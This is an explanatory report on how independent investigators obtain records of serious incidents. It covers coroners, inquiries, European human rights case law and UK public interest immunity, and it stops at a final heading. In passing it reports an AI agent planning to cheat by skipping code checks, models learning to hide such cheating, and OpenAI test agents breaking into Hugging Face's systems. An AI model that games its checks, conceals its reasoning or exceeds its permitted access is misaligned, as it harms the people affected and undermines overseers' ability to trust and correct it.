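# Access of independent investigators to state and developer-held records of serious incidents

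## Why do outside investigators depend on records that others hold?

An independent investigator is a person or body, such as a coroner, public inquiry or air accident board, that examines an incident and is not controlled by anyone whose conduct is in question. Investigators start work after a serious incident, meaning an event that caused, or nearly caused, death, grave injury or large-scale harm. Most of what they can learn about it comes from records that somebody else made, such as radio logs, maintenance files, emails between managers and data from a car's computer. The organisation that made the records is often the one that was in charge when the harm occurred, as when a police force holds the notes of its own operation or a manufacturer holds the data from its own machine. In such cases, the investigator has to ask the party under investigation for evidence that might count against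 it.

Sometimes the party that holds the records conceals them. A crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool football supporters in 1989. An independent inquiry found only in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

Investigators can lack a vital record even when nobody proves concealment. In 2019 a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a young woman in Florida and badly injured her boyfriend. Moments after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, yet Tesla told the lawyers suing it that it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the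 data five years later in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" and denied any impropriety, and the judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional. Outsiders get the same answer whether a company is hiding a record or has not looked for it properly, so the motive made little practical difference to the plaintiffs.

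Investigators who depend on records held by others are also limited in what they can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the underlying model can examine the training data and trace the behaviour, with high confidence, to corrupted examples. The financial firm has logs and prompts but not the model, and reaches a medium-confidence finding about what happened inside its own systems. A regulator with only the assistant's outputs can show that it behaved harmfully, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs. Nobody has yet tested this three-level scheme across a body of real investigations. It is plausible, though, that the evidence that best explains a cause,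 such as training data, usually stays with the developer, where the people harmed are least able to reach it.

### AI agents and the records they leave

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on its own, for instance by browsing the web, running code or making purchases. A transcript records the inputs, actions and outputs of one agent's run. A full transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before they act or answer. This text can be very informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. The paper also warns that the chain of thought does not always match the process that produces a model's answer, and that training a model not to write about cheating can lead it to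 hide the cheating instead. Outsiders seldom see transcripts or the reasoning in them. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and the paper says developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. According to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, even the company's chief executive had to ask OpenAI publicly for the complete records.

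### Who investigates, and with what powers

Investigators differ in who appoints them and whether they can compel anyone to produce evidence. Those with this power usually issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to produce records or testify, or in Britain a formal notice with similar force.

| Investigator | Who appoints it | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner (England and Wales) | The local authority, with the consent of the Lord Chancellor and the Chief Coroner | Yes, once an investigation is open |
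| Public inquiry (United Kingdom) | A government minister | Yes, if it has a statutory basis |
| Accident board | The government, under a statute | Usually |
| Regulator | The government, under a statute | Usually, within its own field |
| Legislative committee | The legislature, from its own members | Often, by subpoena |
| Researchers under an agreement | Their own organisations, with the record holder's consent | No |

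A coroner investigates deaths that were violent or unnatural, have no known cause, or happened in custody. The statutory provision, *Power to require evidence to be given or produced*, lets a senior coroner demand a written statement, a document or any other object for inspection or testing. The power begins when the investigation opens, according to the judiciary's guidance, *Disclosure of documents*.

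Public inquiries start from a weaker position because the government decides whether to hold one. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may set up an inquiry into events that have caused, or could cause, public concern. Section 21 of the Act gives the inquiry's chairman much the same powers as a coroner. The chairman seldom needs to use them, because holders comply with the vast majority of informal requests, according to the official notes to that section. That may be partly because holders know the chairman can compel them. Ministers can also set up non-statutory inquiries, which cannot order documents, summon witnesses or take evidence on oath. This practice is criticised in Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers*.

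Regulators often have strong powers, but a regulator may have approved the machine that failed, which is one reason some governments keep accident boards separate. An independent body may also lack the power to compel access. For example, the European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts on general-purpose AI models. The panel can raise concerns, but only the European Commission can force a company to give access, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out.

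A legislature can open an inquiry quickly and in public. In September 2026 the chairman of a United States Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions about the Hugging Face attack and set a deadline of 1 October for answers and documents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Such a letter is weaker than a subpoena, but the possibility of one gives it some force. Outside researchers have no subpoena power behind their requests. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the same attack, under an agreement that let the company set the period they studied and redact non-public information from their report.

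### Causes and liability

Some investigations are meant to find out why an incident happened and how to prevent another, while others determine who must pay or face punishment. British public inquiries belong to the first group. According to the official notes to section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry has no power to determine civil or criminal liability, even where the public feels strongly that it should. The Florida lawsuit against Tesla belongs to the second group. The jury found the company one-third responsible and awarded $243 million against it.

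Finding causes and establishing liability require different records. An investigator looking for causes wants the design history, the earlier near misses and the warnings that managers discounted, including many things that broke no rule. Establishing liability requires only enough evidence to show that a particular party failed in a particular duty. The aim also affects how the holder behaves, because a company facing only recommendations can be more open than one facing damages, which has every reason to hand over the minimum.

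In practice, establishing facts and assigning fault overlap. An inquiry's account of the facts may leave readers in little doubt about who was at fault, and under the 2005 Act inquiry panels must not hold back for that reason. For certain deaths, human rights law goes further and requires an investigation capable of identifying those responsible. Lawsuits also sometimes uncover more than official investigations do. In the Tesla case, the police investigator left a company service centre with data that a technician described as corrupted, and the plaintiffs eventually recovered the snapshot.

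### Five points at which access can fail

To use a record, an investigator has to know that it exists, get it preserved, obtain it, test whether it is complete, and publish what it shows. An invented incident helps show how these steps differ. A hospital uses an AI agent from an outside company to reorder medicines. One night the agent cancels the standing order for a heart drug, and two patients die before the staff can find more. A coroner opens an investigation. The supplier's servers hold a transcript of the agent's run that night, which would explain the cancellation.

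A power to demand documents is of little use to someone who does not know what to ask for. In one version of the story, the coroner never hears of the transcript. The hospital's screens show only a cancelled order, so the coroner asks for the order history, and the supplier sends only that. Even the victim of an attack can lack the knowledge needed to ask for the right records. WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems but learned only days later that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

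One remedy is to require record holders to volunteer information. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, would place British public bodies under a duty of candour in inquiries and investigations, backed by criminal liability. It would also cover some private contractors. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* quotes the government's example of a company that supplies a public authority with defective software that harms members of the public. The bill had passed the House of Commons but was still before the House of Lords in October 2026.

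Mandatory incident reports are another remedy, but what they cover depends on how the law defines an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. If a pharmacist had caught the cancelled order in time, that definition would probably not have covered the event. California's law is broader in one respect, since it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before any harm results.

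Now suppose the coroner does know about the transcript but asks for it in the sixth week, and the supplier deletes such files after 30 days. The evidence is gone, though nobody has broken a rule. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they would normally store nothing. Other traces last far less time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with the working memory of the chips, which the next request may overwrite. The model itself is among the longest-lasting evidence, but the supplier may have updated its service by the time an investigator comes to test it, so the version that cancelled the order may no longer be running anywhere.

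In a third version, the transcript survives but the supplier refuses to hand it over. This is the easiest failure to fight, because the coroner knows about it. In England, a supplier that ignores a coroner's notice can face criminal penalties, but the notice is much harder to enforce if the supplier's servers and staff are abroad. A researcher working under an agreement cannot issue such a notice at all.

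A partial record can mislead more than a missing one. Suppose the supplier readily hands over forty pages, but they omit the twenty minutes in which the agent read a faulty stock count. The pages look complete, so the coroner concludes that the agent cancelled the order for no reason. Only a second source can reveal the gap, such as the pharmacy system's own timestamps for each request the agent made. Wijk and colleagues used a similar check at OpenAI. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that produced each one. Such a check requires material that the holder did not select, or at least selected for a different purpose.

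Last, the coroner may read and understand the whole transcript, but under a court order that keeps its contents confidential. The published findings therefore contain little more than the words "a software fault". Other hospitals running the same agent cannot tell whether they have the same fault, and the families have to take the conclusion on trust.

### The usual grounds for refusal

Holders who openly decline to disclose a record mostly cite national security, trade secrets or privacy. These grounds protect different people, so an arrangement that meets one objection may not address another.

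States withhold records on grounds of national security, arguing that disclosure would expose sources, methods or weaknesses and so endanger people who have nothing to do with the case. This argument is hard to test because the reasons for secrecy may themselves be secret. Britain's Hillsborough Law stalled for a time over whether it should apply to the intelligence services. Lawless reported that the government eventually agreed it should, but with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security.

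An AI developer may want to protect trade secrets from competitors, such as its model, its training methods, or the code that connects the model to its tools. Investigators are not competitors, so controlled access can often address this concern. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine a model on the developer's premises, or through a restricted connection with technical support. The concern is stronger when findings are published, because competitors can read them too.

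Privacy protects people who may have no say in the dispute. The hospital transcript might contain patients' names and diagnoses, and an agent's logs can hold whatever its users typed. The usual answer is redaction, the removal of information before others see a document. Redaction has limits, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from anonymised data. A duty of confidentiality does not always entitle the holder to refuse an investigator. Machover explains in *Binding the Crown* that HMRC, the British tax authority, took a dispute over a coroner's notice to the High Court, which held that Crown officers must produce the documents even when a statute binds them to confidentiality.

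## What makes an investigation effective?

A record holder's objections carry less weight when the law obliges the state to find out what happened. In Europe that obligation comes from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states. Article 2 protects the right to life and does not mention investigations, but since 1995 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has read into it a duty to investigate certain deaths. Lawyers call this duty the procedural obligation, to distinguish it from the state's duty not to cause the death. An investigation that satisfies it is "effective", meaning that it can establish the facts and identify those responsible.

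### How the duty arose

In 1988, soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces regiment, shot dead three people in Gibraltar whom they suspected of preparing an IRA bombing. In *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to nine that the killings breached Article 2. The court also stated the duty to investigate for the first time, in response to the families' complaint about the inquest.

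In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the court reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be ineffective without a procedure for reviewing whether they had used lethal force lawfully. The right to life therefore implies "some form of effective official investigation" when the use of force kills someone. The court did not need to decide what form, because it considered the Gibraltar inquest adequate. The inquest had lasted 19 days and heard 79 witnesses, and the families' lawyers had cross-examined soldiers and police officers who planned the operation. The families objected that the Crown's lawyers had seen witness statements in advance while theirs had not, and that government secrecy certificates had limited the questioning. The court accepted that the inquest might have had shortcomings but did not think they had substantially hampered it.

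The European Court of Human Rights set out fuller criteria for investigations, which later judgments cite, in *Case of Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a case about a much weaker inquest in Belfast. In November 1992 a sergeant in the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), then Northern Ireland's police force, shot and killed Pearse Jordan, an unarmed man of 22, after a car chase. All three bullets hit him from behind. The sergeant said he had called out a warning and fired when Jordan spun round to face him. Four passers-by said they had heard no warning and had seen nothing threatening. Jordan's father brought the case, and the judges declined to choose between these accounts because a civil claim and the inquest were still pending. They ruled only on the investigation and found that it breached Article 2.

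### The criteria, and how investigations fail them

The authorities must act on their own initiative once they learn of a death. They cannot wait for relatives to complain or leave them to run the inquiry. The court did not count the father's civil claim towards meeting the United Kingdom's duty, because he had to bring it himself and it could not lead to anyone's punishment. Lawsuits sometimes produce vital evidence, as the Florida case against Tesla did, but a state cannot rely on them to meet this duty.

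**Independence.** Investigators must have no hierarchical or institutional link with the people implicated, and they must also be independent in practice. The officers who investigated the Belfast shooting belonged to the RUC and answered to the same chief constable as the sergeant. The Independent Commission for Police Complaints, an outside body, supervised them, and one of its members sat in on the sergeant's interviews. The court held that this supervision was not a sufficient safeguard because officers connected with those under investigation had done almost all the work. Investigators can also lack practical independence without any such link. The judgment cites an earlier Turkish case in which a public prosecutor, investigating a girl's death during an alleged clash, relied heavily on information from the gendarmes implicated in it. Investigators who have only the record holder's account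 run a similar risk, whatever their formal status.

The investigation must be **adequate**, meaning capable of establishing what happened and, where appropriate, of leading to the identification and punishment of those responsible. Investigators must take reasonable steps to secure evidence, including eyewitness testimony, forensic evidence and, where appropriate, an autopsy. The RUC did fairly well on this requirement. Officers had moved some of the cars from the scene, but the court did not think this had obstructed the investigation.

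The inquest was less effective. The jury could not return a verdict of unlawful killing, so the inquest could play no effective role in bringing about a prosecution. Northern Ireland's rules also prevented the coroner from compelling a person suspected of causing a death to give evidence. The sergeant said he would not appear, and the coroner received the records of his two police interviews instead. The European Court of Human Rights found this insufficient because nobody could properly assess the sergeant's credibility on the most important facts from written records alone. Access to documents does not make an investigation adequate if nobody can question the people whose accounts they contain.

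**Promptness** matters because delay lets evidence decay and can make the authorities appear to collude in what happened. The Belfast inquest opened more than 25 months after the shooting and was still unfinished when the court ruled, over eight years after the death. The RUC had taken almost a year to send the coroner its case papers and never explained why. The British government fairly replied that the father had requested or agreed to all the long adjournments, but he had mostly been trying to get witness statements or waiting to learn whether families could have legal aid. The court doubted whether a system that needed such delays to be fair to the family could provide both speed and access. Some Northern Irish cases have gone on far longer. *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (Sales and Stephens, 2025), a United Kingdom Supreme Court judgment, records that the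 chief constable acknowledges there has still been no effective investigation of a murder committed in 1994.

**Public scrutiny.** The public must be able to see enough of the investigation, or of its results, to hold the authorities to account. How much they must see varies from case to case. Publishing police files can harm private individuals or other inquiries, so the state need not do so automatically and can provide the necessary openness at another stage. In the Jordan case, the state did not provide it at any stage. The Director of Public Prosecutions, whose independence the court did not doubt, decided against prosecuting and gave no reasons, so the family could not challenge the decision.

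**Involvement of the next of kin.** Relatives must be able to take part as far as necessary to protect their legitimate interests. The Jordan family could not read a witness's statement until that witness was giving evidence, while the police had lawyers and full access to the relevant documents. The court had tolerated a similar imbalance in Gibraltar, where the inquest was quick and thorough. By 2001 it put more emphasis on informing families and held that the old disclosure practice had not fairly protected the father's interests. British practice had begun to change by then, and guidance recommended that police disclose statements 28 days in advance.

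Secrecy does not automatically breach any of these criteria. Two ministers had issued certificates to keep national security information out of the Belfast inquest, and the court found no sign that the certificates had prevented anyone from examining the circumstances of the death. An objection to secrecy is therefore strongest when the withheld material bears on how the person died. British courts have had to decide for themselves who should judge that when only the government has seen the documents.

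### The dispute over independence in Tunç

The Jordan judgment left it unclear whether a formal link between investigators and the institution involved is enough to make an investigation ineffective, or whether the link must also have done some harm. The court considered this question in a case about a Turkish conscript, Cihan Tunç, who died in February 2004, aged 20, while guarding an oil company's site. He was shot with his own rifle at a sentry post he had not been assigned to. Another conscript, M.S., had been with him shortly before and said he was a few metres outside when he heard the shot. Tests found gunshot residue on both men's hands.

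A military prosecutor went to the hospital within hours, supervised an autopsy and questioned M.S. Four months later, the prosecutor concluded that nobody else was responsible. The family appealed, and a military court ordered further work on the bullet's path and the residue. After a reconstruction, experts concluded that Tunç had pulled the trigger by accident while leaning on the rifle to stand up. The military court then closed the case, ten months after the death.

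There were good reasons to doubt the independence of both institutions. A military commander's appraisals could affect the promotion of prosecutors and judges, and one of the military court's three members was a serving officer who lacked the other judges' safeguards. Turkey's Constitutional Court later struck down both arrangements. In *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v. Turkey*, a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 2 in 2013 by four votes to three. The 17-judge Grand Chamber reversed that result in 2015 by twelve votes to five.

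The majority distinguished Article 2 from Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial. Under Article 6, judges consider factors such as how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve and whether the tribunal appears independent. Under Article 2, they look at the particular investigation as a whole, and investigators need only be sufficiently independent of the people and structures whose responsibility is likely to be in question. Doubt about the investigators' formal status does not decide the question, but it leads the court to examine their conduct more strictly. The majority therefore asked whether the prosecutor had ties to the likely suspect and whether his conduct showed bias. It found no such ties. He had pursued the possibility of a crime, and the military court had at first ruled in the family's favour.

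This is less demanding than the Jordan judgment seemed to require. *Strasbourg's U-Turn on Independence as Part of an Effective Investigation* (2015), a commentary published by Cambridge University Press, presents it as a reversal. The results of the two cases can be reconciled, because the RUC investigators and the sergeant served under one chief constable, whereas the Turkish prosecutor had no connection with the gendarmes at the site. The majority also stressed that suspicion fell on one conscript and not on the security forces as an institution, which was not true of the Belfast shooting. But the court's method did change. In Jordan, it counted the common chain of command as a failing without asking whether this had spoiled any evidence. After Tunç, a court has to ask how far a lack of independence impaired the investigation.

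That question is hard to answer if the investigators overlooked the evidence that would have revealed the harm. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Spielmann, Karakaş and colleagues (2015) accepted that judges should examine the particular investigation, but thought the majority had excused too much. Nobody had taken fingerprints from the rifle. The majority said that doing so was standard procedure, but did not think the omission decisive because M.S. admitted having moved the weapon. The dissenters replied that a person moving a rifle would not normally hold it by the trigger, so finding his prints on the trigger could have changed the inquiry. Nor had anyone questioned a soldier who helped take Tunç to hospital. The majority observed that the family had never asked for either step, but that is hard to reconcile with the rule that the authorities must act on their own initiative.

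The dissenters' best point is that they could find no reference to the bullet in the file. Investigators had inferred its path from a mark on the concrete ceiling, but the dissenters argued that without the bullet, anything could have made that mark at any time. If somebody standing had shot Tunç as he sat, the bullet could have gone through him into the earth floor. The army had cemented over that floor before the reconstruction, saying that it wanted to keep uniforms clean. The majority thought this harmless because the ceiling height had not changed.

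Spielmann and colleagues also argued that the court should be stricter when a death occurs in a place under the authorities' exclusive control, where the authorities may be the only people with the information to confirm or refute an allegation. They overstated their case by describing every body involved as military, since a civilian prosecutor had supervised the work at the scene and a police laboratory had carried out the ballistic tests. But a military prosecutor led the investigation, and the family could appeal only to a military court. The dissenters' argument seems stronger on the evidence, but the majority's approach to independence is the law.

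### A duty of means and not of result

Both sides in Tunç agreed that the procedural obligation is one of means. The authorities must take the reasonable steps available to them, but they do not breach Article 2 merely by failing to find the truth, and relatives have no right to a prosecution or conviction. A duty of result would often be impossible to meet, because witnesses die or lie and some evidence disappears before anyone knows that a crime may have occurred. It would also pressure investigators to name a culprit on weak evidence.

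The European Court of Human Rights takes account of the practical realities of investigation work when it judges effectiveness, rather than applying a checklist. Investigators need not agree to every request from a relative, but they must follow obvious lines of inquiry and base their conclusions on a thorough and impartial analysis of everything relevant. A missing record can therefore have quite different legal consequences depending on how it came to be missing. Investigators who ask for it at once and learn that it no longer exists have probably done what they could. If they ask months later, or never, they have missed a reasonable step, even if it turns out that the record would not have helped them.

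### Standards outside Europe

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights, took a similar position in Velásquez Rodríguez v Honduras in 1988, seven years before the McCann judgment. The case concerned Manfredo Velásquez, one of the people who disappeared between 1981 and 1984 under a practice that Honduran officials carried out or tolerated. The court held that a state must use the means at its disposal to investigate seriously, identify those responsible, punish them and compensate the victim. A state does not breach this duty merely because its investigation fails, but it must not conduct the investigation as "a mere formality preordained to be ineffective".

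Honduras fell far short of this. Its courts did not process a single application to have Velásquez brought before a judge. The armed forces, accused of the disappearances, investigated themselves, and the government often asked relatives for conclusive proof. The Inter-American Court's duty to investigate is in some ways wider than the European one. It covers violations of any right in the American Convention, not only the right to life, and lasts as long as a missing person's fate is uncertain. It also covers private wrongdoers, because the court reasons that a government that does not seriously investigate them is in a sense helping them.

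The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) publishes a guide for investigators, *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017). It is named after the Minnesota lawyers' group that led the drafting of the original in the 1980s. The Protocol is an expert document, not a treaty, but international courts have used it, including the European Court of Human Rights and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. According to *Office of High Commissioner Launches Revised Guidelines for Investigating Unlawful Killings*, it covers potentially unlawful deaths and suspected enforced disappearances for which a state may be responsible, through action or inaction.

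The Protocol, as quoted by Just Security, a website on law and security, requires a state to investigate once it "knows or should have known" of a potentially unlawful death. A reasonable allegation is enough. Investigations must be prompt, effective and thorough, independent and impartial, and transparent, which largely matches the European criteria. The Protocol differs mainly in the practical guidance OHCHR gives on interviews, crime scenes, autopsies and handling digital evidence, whereas the Strasbourg judges avoid checklists. Someone planning an investigation will therefore find the Protocol more useful than the case law, which is better suited to challenging one.

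### Accidents and dangerous activities

The early European cases were about shootings by soldiers and police, but Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004) was about a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. The explosion, in April 1993, caused a landslide that buried homes in the slum beside the tip and killed nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives. An expert report had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. The Strasbourg court held that the duty to safeguard life under Article 2 applies to any activity, public or private, that may put life at risk, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. It rejected the Turkish government's argument for a narrower reading, which was that otherwise merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station might count as a violation. Whether the state is responsible in a particular case depends partly on how serious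 the risk was and who created it.

The court reasoned that after a killing by state agents, the circumstances may be known largely to officials. The same is often true of industrial disasters, where public authorities may be the only ones who know enough to explain a complex chain of causes. An investigation must therefore look for failings in the regulatory system as well as identify the officials involved. Civil or disciplinary proceedings can ordinarily be a sufficient response to an unintentional death, but the state may have to prosecute if officials fully understood a danger to life and failed to use their powers to prevent it.

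Turkey investigated the explosion promptly and identified those responsible, but it still breached the procedural obligation because its courts convicted two mayors only of negligence in their duties, not of any offence relating to the deaths, and gave them suspended fines worth about €9.70 each.

The judgment applies to private companies only indirectly. A city council ran the tip, and the passage on investigations refers to events "under the responsibility of the public authorities". When a private company runs a dangerous activity, the state's responsibility is likely to depend on how it licensed and supervised that company. The duty to investigate is simpler where there may have been a crime. The European Court of Human Rights requires an investigation whenever someone suffers life-threatening injuries in suspicious circumstances, even if the presumed attacker is a private person.

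### Which AI incidents the duty reaches

Under these judgments, Article 2 would require a state bound by the Convention to investigate a death to which an AI system contributed if the circumstances were suspicious or suggested that public authorities had failed to control a known danger. A life-threatening injury could also trigger this duty. The duty could plausibly apply in the invented case of the hospital agent that cancelled an order for heart medicine, particularly if the hospital were public. A coroner who had the power to demand the agent's transcript in the first week, but waited until the supplier had deleted it, would have trouble showing that the authorities took reasonable steps to secure the evidence.

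The duty would fall on the state. Article 2 does not itself oblige a supplier to keep or hand over transcripts, so investigators would need domestic laws that do. It also matters where the incident happens. The United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, is not a party to either the European or the American Convention. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that also protects life, but no court like the one in Strasbourg can give a binding judgment against it under that treaty.

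Article 2 does not apply to a computer intrusion without casualties, however large. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was such an intrusion, so no European government had a duty under Article 2 to investigate it. The criteria in the Jordan and Tunç judgments also did not bind OpenAI or the outside researchers it admitted. Article 2 would apply if a similar intrusion disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died.

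For incidents like the Hugging Face attack, then, the criteria can be used to judge an investigation but are not legally binding. Most of them apply easily. One can ask whether investigators were independent of the developer in practice, whether they secured the transcripts before anyone deleted them, and whether the public can see enough of the findings to judge them. Hugging Face's position resembles that of a victim's next of kin in one respect, because it suffered the harm while another party held most of the records. The requirement that an investigation be able to lead to punishment fits less well, because an inquiry into why AI agents misbehaved may be valuable even if nobody committed an offence.

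## Who decides in Britain whether security justifies withholding records?

In Britain a court makes the final decision, but it must normally accept a minister's view of how much harm disclosure would do to national security. The court applies public interest immunity, a rule that keeps relevant evidence out of proceedings when disclosing it would harm the public interest more than help it. The rule covers civil trials, inquests and public inquiries. Judges took the final decision away from ministers in 1968. In December 2025 a Supreme Court judgment on a Belfast inquest left the decision with the courts but made a minister's assessment of the danger very hard to challenge.

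### From the minister's word to the court's

In June 1939 the submarine Thetis sank during trials in Liverpool Bay, and 99 men died. Relatives sued the builder, Cammell Laird, and asked for the plans and other papers, but the Admiralty told the company not to produce them. In Duncan v Cammell Laird (1942), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges could not question a minister's objection if he made it in the proper form. The case for secrecy was strong because Britain was at war and the papers described a warship, but the rule covered far more than military secrets. A minister could withhold a whole class of documents, regardless of what each one contained, on the ground that the public service needed them kept confidential.

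Conway v Rimmer (1968), which did not involve national security, ended the rule that courts had to accept a minister's objection to producing documents. Michael Conway, a probationary police constable, was acquitted of stealing a torch and sued the superintendent behind the prosecution. The Home Secretary objected to producing the police reports on Conway's performance. The House of Lords sent for the reports, read them and ordered their disclosure. From then on, judges would weigh the harm of disclosure against the needs of justice. Lord Reid, one of the judges, accepted that ministers might still have reasons that judges lacked the experience to weigh, and that the minister's view should then prevail.

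In R v Chief Constable of West Midlands Police, ex parte Wiley, reported in 1995, the House of Lords refused to treat all files from investigations of police complaints as immune from disclosure. Lord Woolf confirmed that the courts must have final responsibility for deciding what evidence is available to them. He also thought a court would hardly ever disagree with a minister who favoured disclosing his own department's papers. Ministers have therefore kept considerable practical control, because they can usually release a secret when they want to.

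### How a claim works

The Belfast inquest shows how a minister makes a claim on security grounds. Sales and Stephens, the justices who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, described these steps:

1. The minister asks whether the document is relevant to the proceedings.
2. If it is, the minister asks whether disclosure would create a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest, such as national security.
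3. The minister weighs that harm against the public interest in disclosure. If the harm seems greater, the minister signs a certificate. A secret schedule tells the judge or coroner what the information is and what damage its release would do.
4. The judge or coroner weighs the same interests and decides whether to uphold the claim. They also consider whether they could safely release a gist, a short summary of the secret material.
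5. If the claim succeeds, the evidence is inadmissible. A coroner who has read it still cannot use it to decide how someone died.

Many claims in Northern Ireland involve the government's policy of neither confirming nor denying that someone was an informer. A Northern Irish judge explained the reasons for it in 2003, when Freddie Scappaticci asked the government to deny that he had been its agent inside the IRA. Confirming that someone is an agent puts that person in immediate danger. A truthful denial protects one person, but the next time the government declines to comment on someone, people will assume that person is an agent. If the government denied every allegation, nobody would believe the denials. Informers who saw the government make exceptions might also stop supplying information.

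This reasoning is sound for named individuals, but it does not settle how far the policy should extend. In the Belfast case, no one had publicly named an alleged informer. The government did not want to reveal whether any informer had been involved, directly or indirectly, or whether the information came from another secret method. According to *Law, Secrecy and the “Smothering Blanket” of National Security* (McEvoy and Holder, 2026), the High Court judge held that the policy is not a legal principle and that courts must examine it like any other reason for withholding evidence. The Supreme Court also decided the case under the ordinary rules of immunity.

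### The Thompson inquest

On the night of 27 April 1994, Liam Paul Thompson, aged 25, was a passenger in a friend's taxi in Springfield Park, a nationalist part of west Belfast. Gunmen came through a hole in the peace line, a barrier between nationalist and unionist districts, and shot him at close range. The Ulster Freedom Fighters, a loyalist paramilitary group, claimed responsibility. The driver was going to collect another passenger nearby, but evidence suggests nobody at that address had rung for a taxi, so the call may have been a decoy.

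Thompson's family and neighbours suspect that the security forces failed to prevent the attack or even helped it happen. Residents say they told the police about the hole that day. The observation towers of an army barracks overlooked the area. The family says that days earlier police had found a map of the taxi firm's depot in the locker of a Royal Marine whom they arrested for passing information to the Ulster Freedom Fighters. The coroner therefore had to ask whether anyone in the security forces had helped the killers, and whether an informer had warned of the attack.

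The inquest opened in 1995, but hearings did not begin until April 2023. Parliament then passed an Act that gave the coroner, Louisa Fee, until 1 May 2024 to finish hearing evidence. The police had given her seven folders of secret documents. In March 2024 she upheld a minister's immunity claim over all of them, but decided to release a gist of the seventh folder, which she considered centrally important.

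The chief constable, Jon Boutcher, and the Northern Ireland Secretary both went to court to stop the coroner, Fee, from releasing her gist. Ten days later, Boutcher proposed a revised gist that he thought was general enough to do no harm, and Fee adopted it. The minister objected to that version too. The High Court refused to intervene, as did the Court of Appeal by two to one, because they thought the coroner had wide discretion and had used it reasonably. The gists stayed secret while the minister appealed, and the deadline passed.

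### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in December 2025 and blocked both gists. It held that a coroner must accept a minister's assessment of the damage to national security unless the minister ignored something relevant, had no supporting evidence or was irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister could have reached that assessment. The coroner then weighs the damage against the public interest in investigating the death. A coroner who rejects the minister's assessment must explain why.

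This gives coroners less freedom to reject a minister's view. In a 2013 case about the death of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, the High Court had said that a coroner could do so for "cogent or solid reasons", wording that Sales and Stephens thought could mislead. Fee had concluded that a gist would reduce or remove the danger, but under the new test she could not rely on her own view of the danger without first finding the minister's view irrational or unsupported. She should also have asked for the minister's views on the gists before deciding to release them.

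The Supreme Court also changed the test for reviewing a coroner's decision. The lower courts had asked only whether a reasonable coroner could have made Fee's decision. The Supreme Court held that public interest immunity is a rule of evidence and gives a coroner no discretion, so a reviewing court must decide for itself where the public interest lies. That court owes considerable deference to the minister's assessment of the harm from disclosure, but none to the coroner's view of the balance.

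If public bodies disagree about the harm disclosure would cause, they should consult each other before going to court. If they still cannot agree, the court will ordinarily rely on the minister's view. *Public Interest Immunity and Inquests*, written by barristers for the UK Inquest Law Blog, advises coroners to be guided by whichever authority has primary responsibility for the interest at stake.

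When the justices weighed the interests themselves, they found that the balance was clearly against disclosure. The inquest could no longer reach a verdict because the deadline had passed. Fee had also concluded that, even with more time, she could not have investigated the death properly without the withheld evidence. The justices thought both gists were so short and abstract that she could not have based any finding on them. A gist that settled an important question in an inquest that could still finish would have a better chance of being disclosed. But the court left open whether the public interest in an inquest weighs as much as the public interest in deciding a civil claim, so a future coroner might find disclosure harder to justify.

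### Is the minister the right judge of harm?

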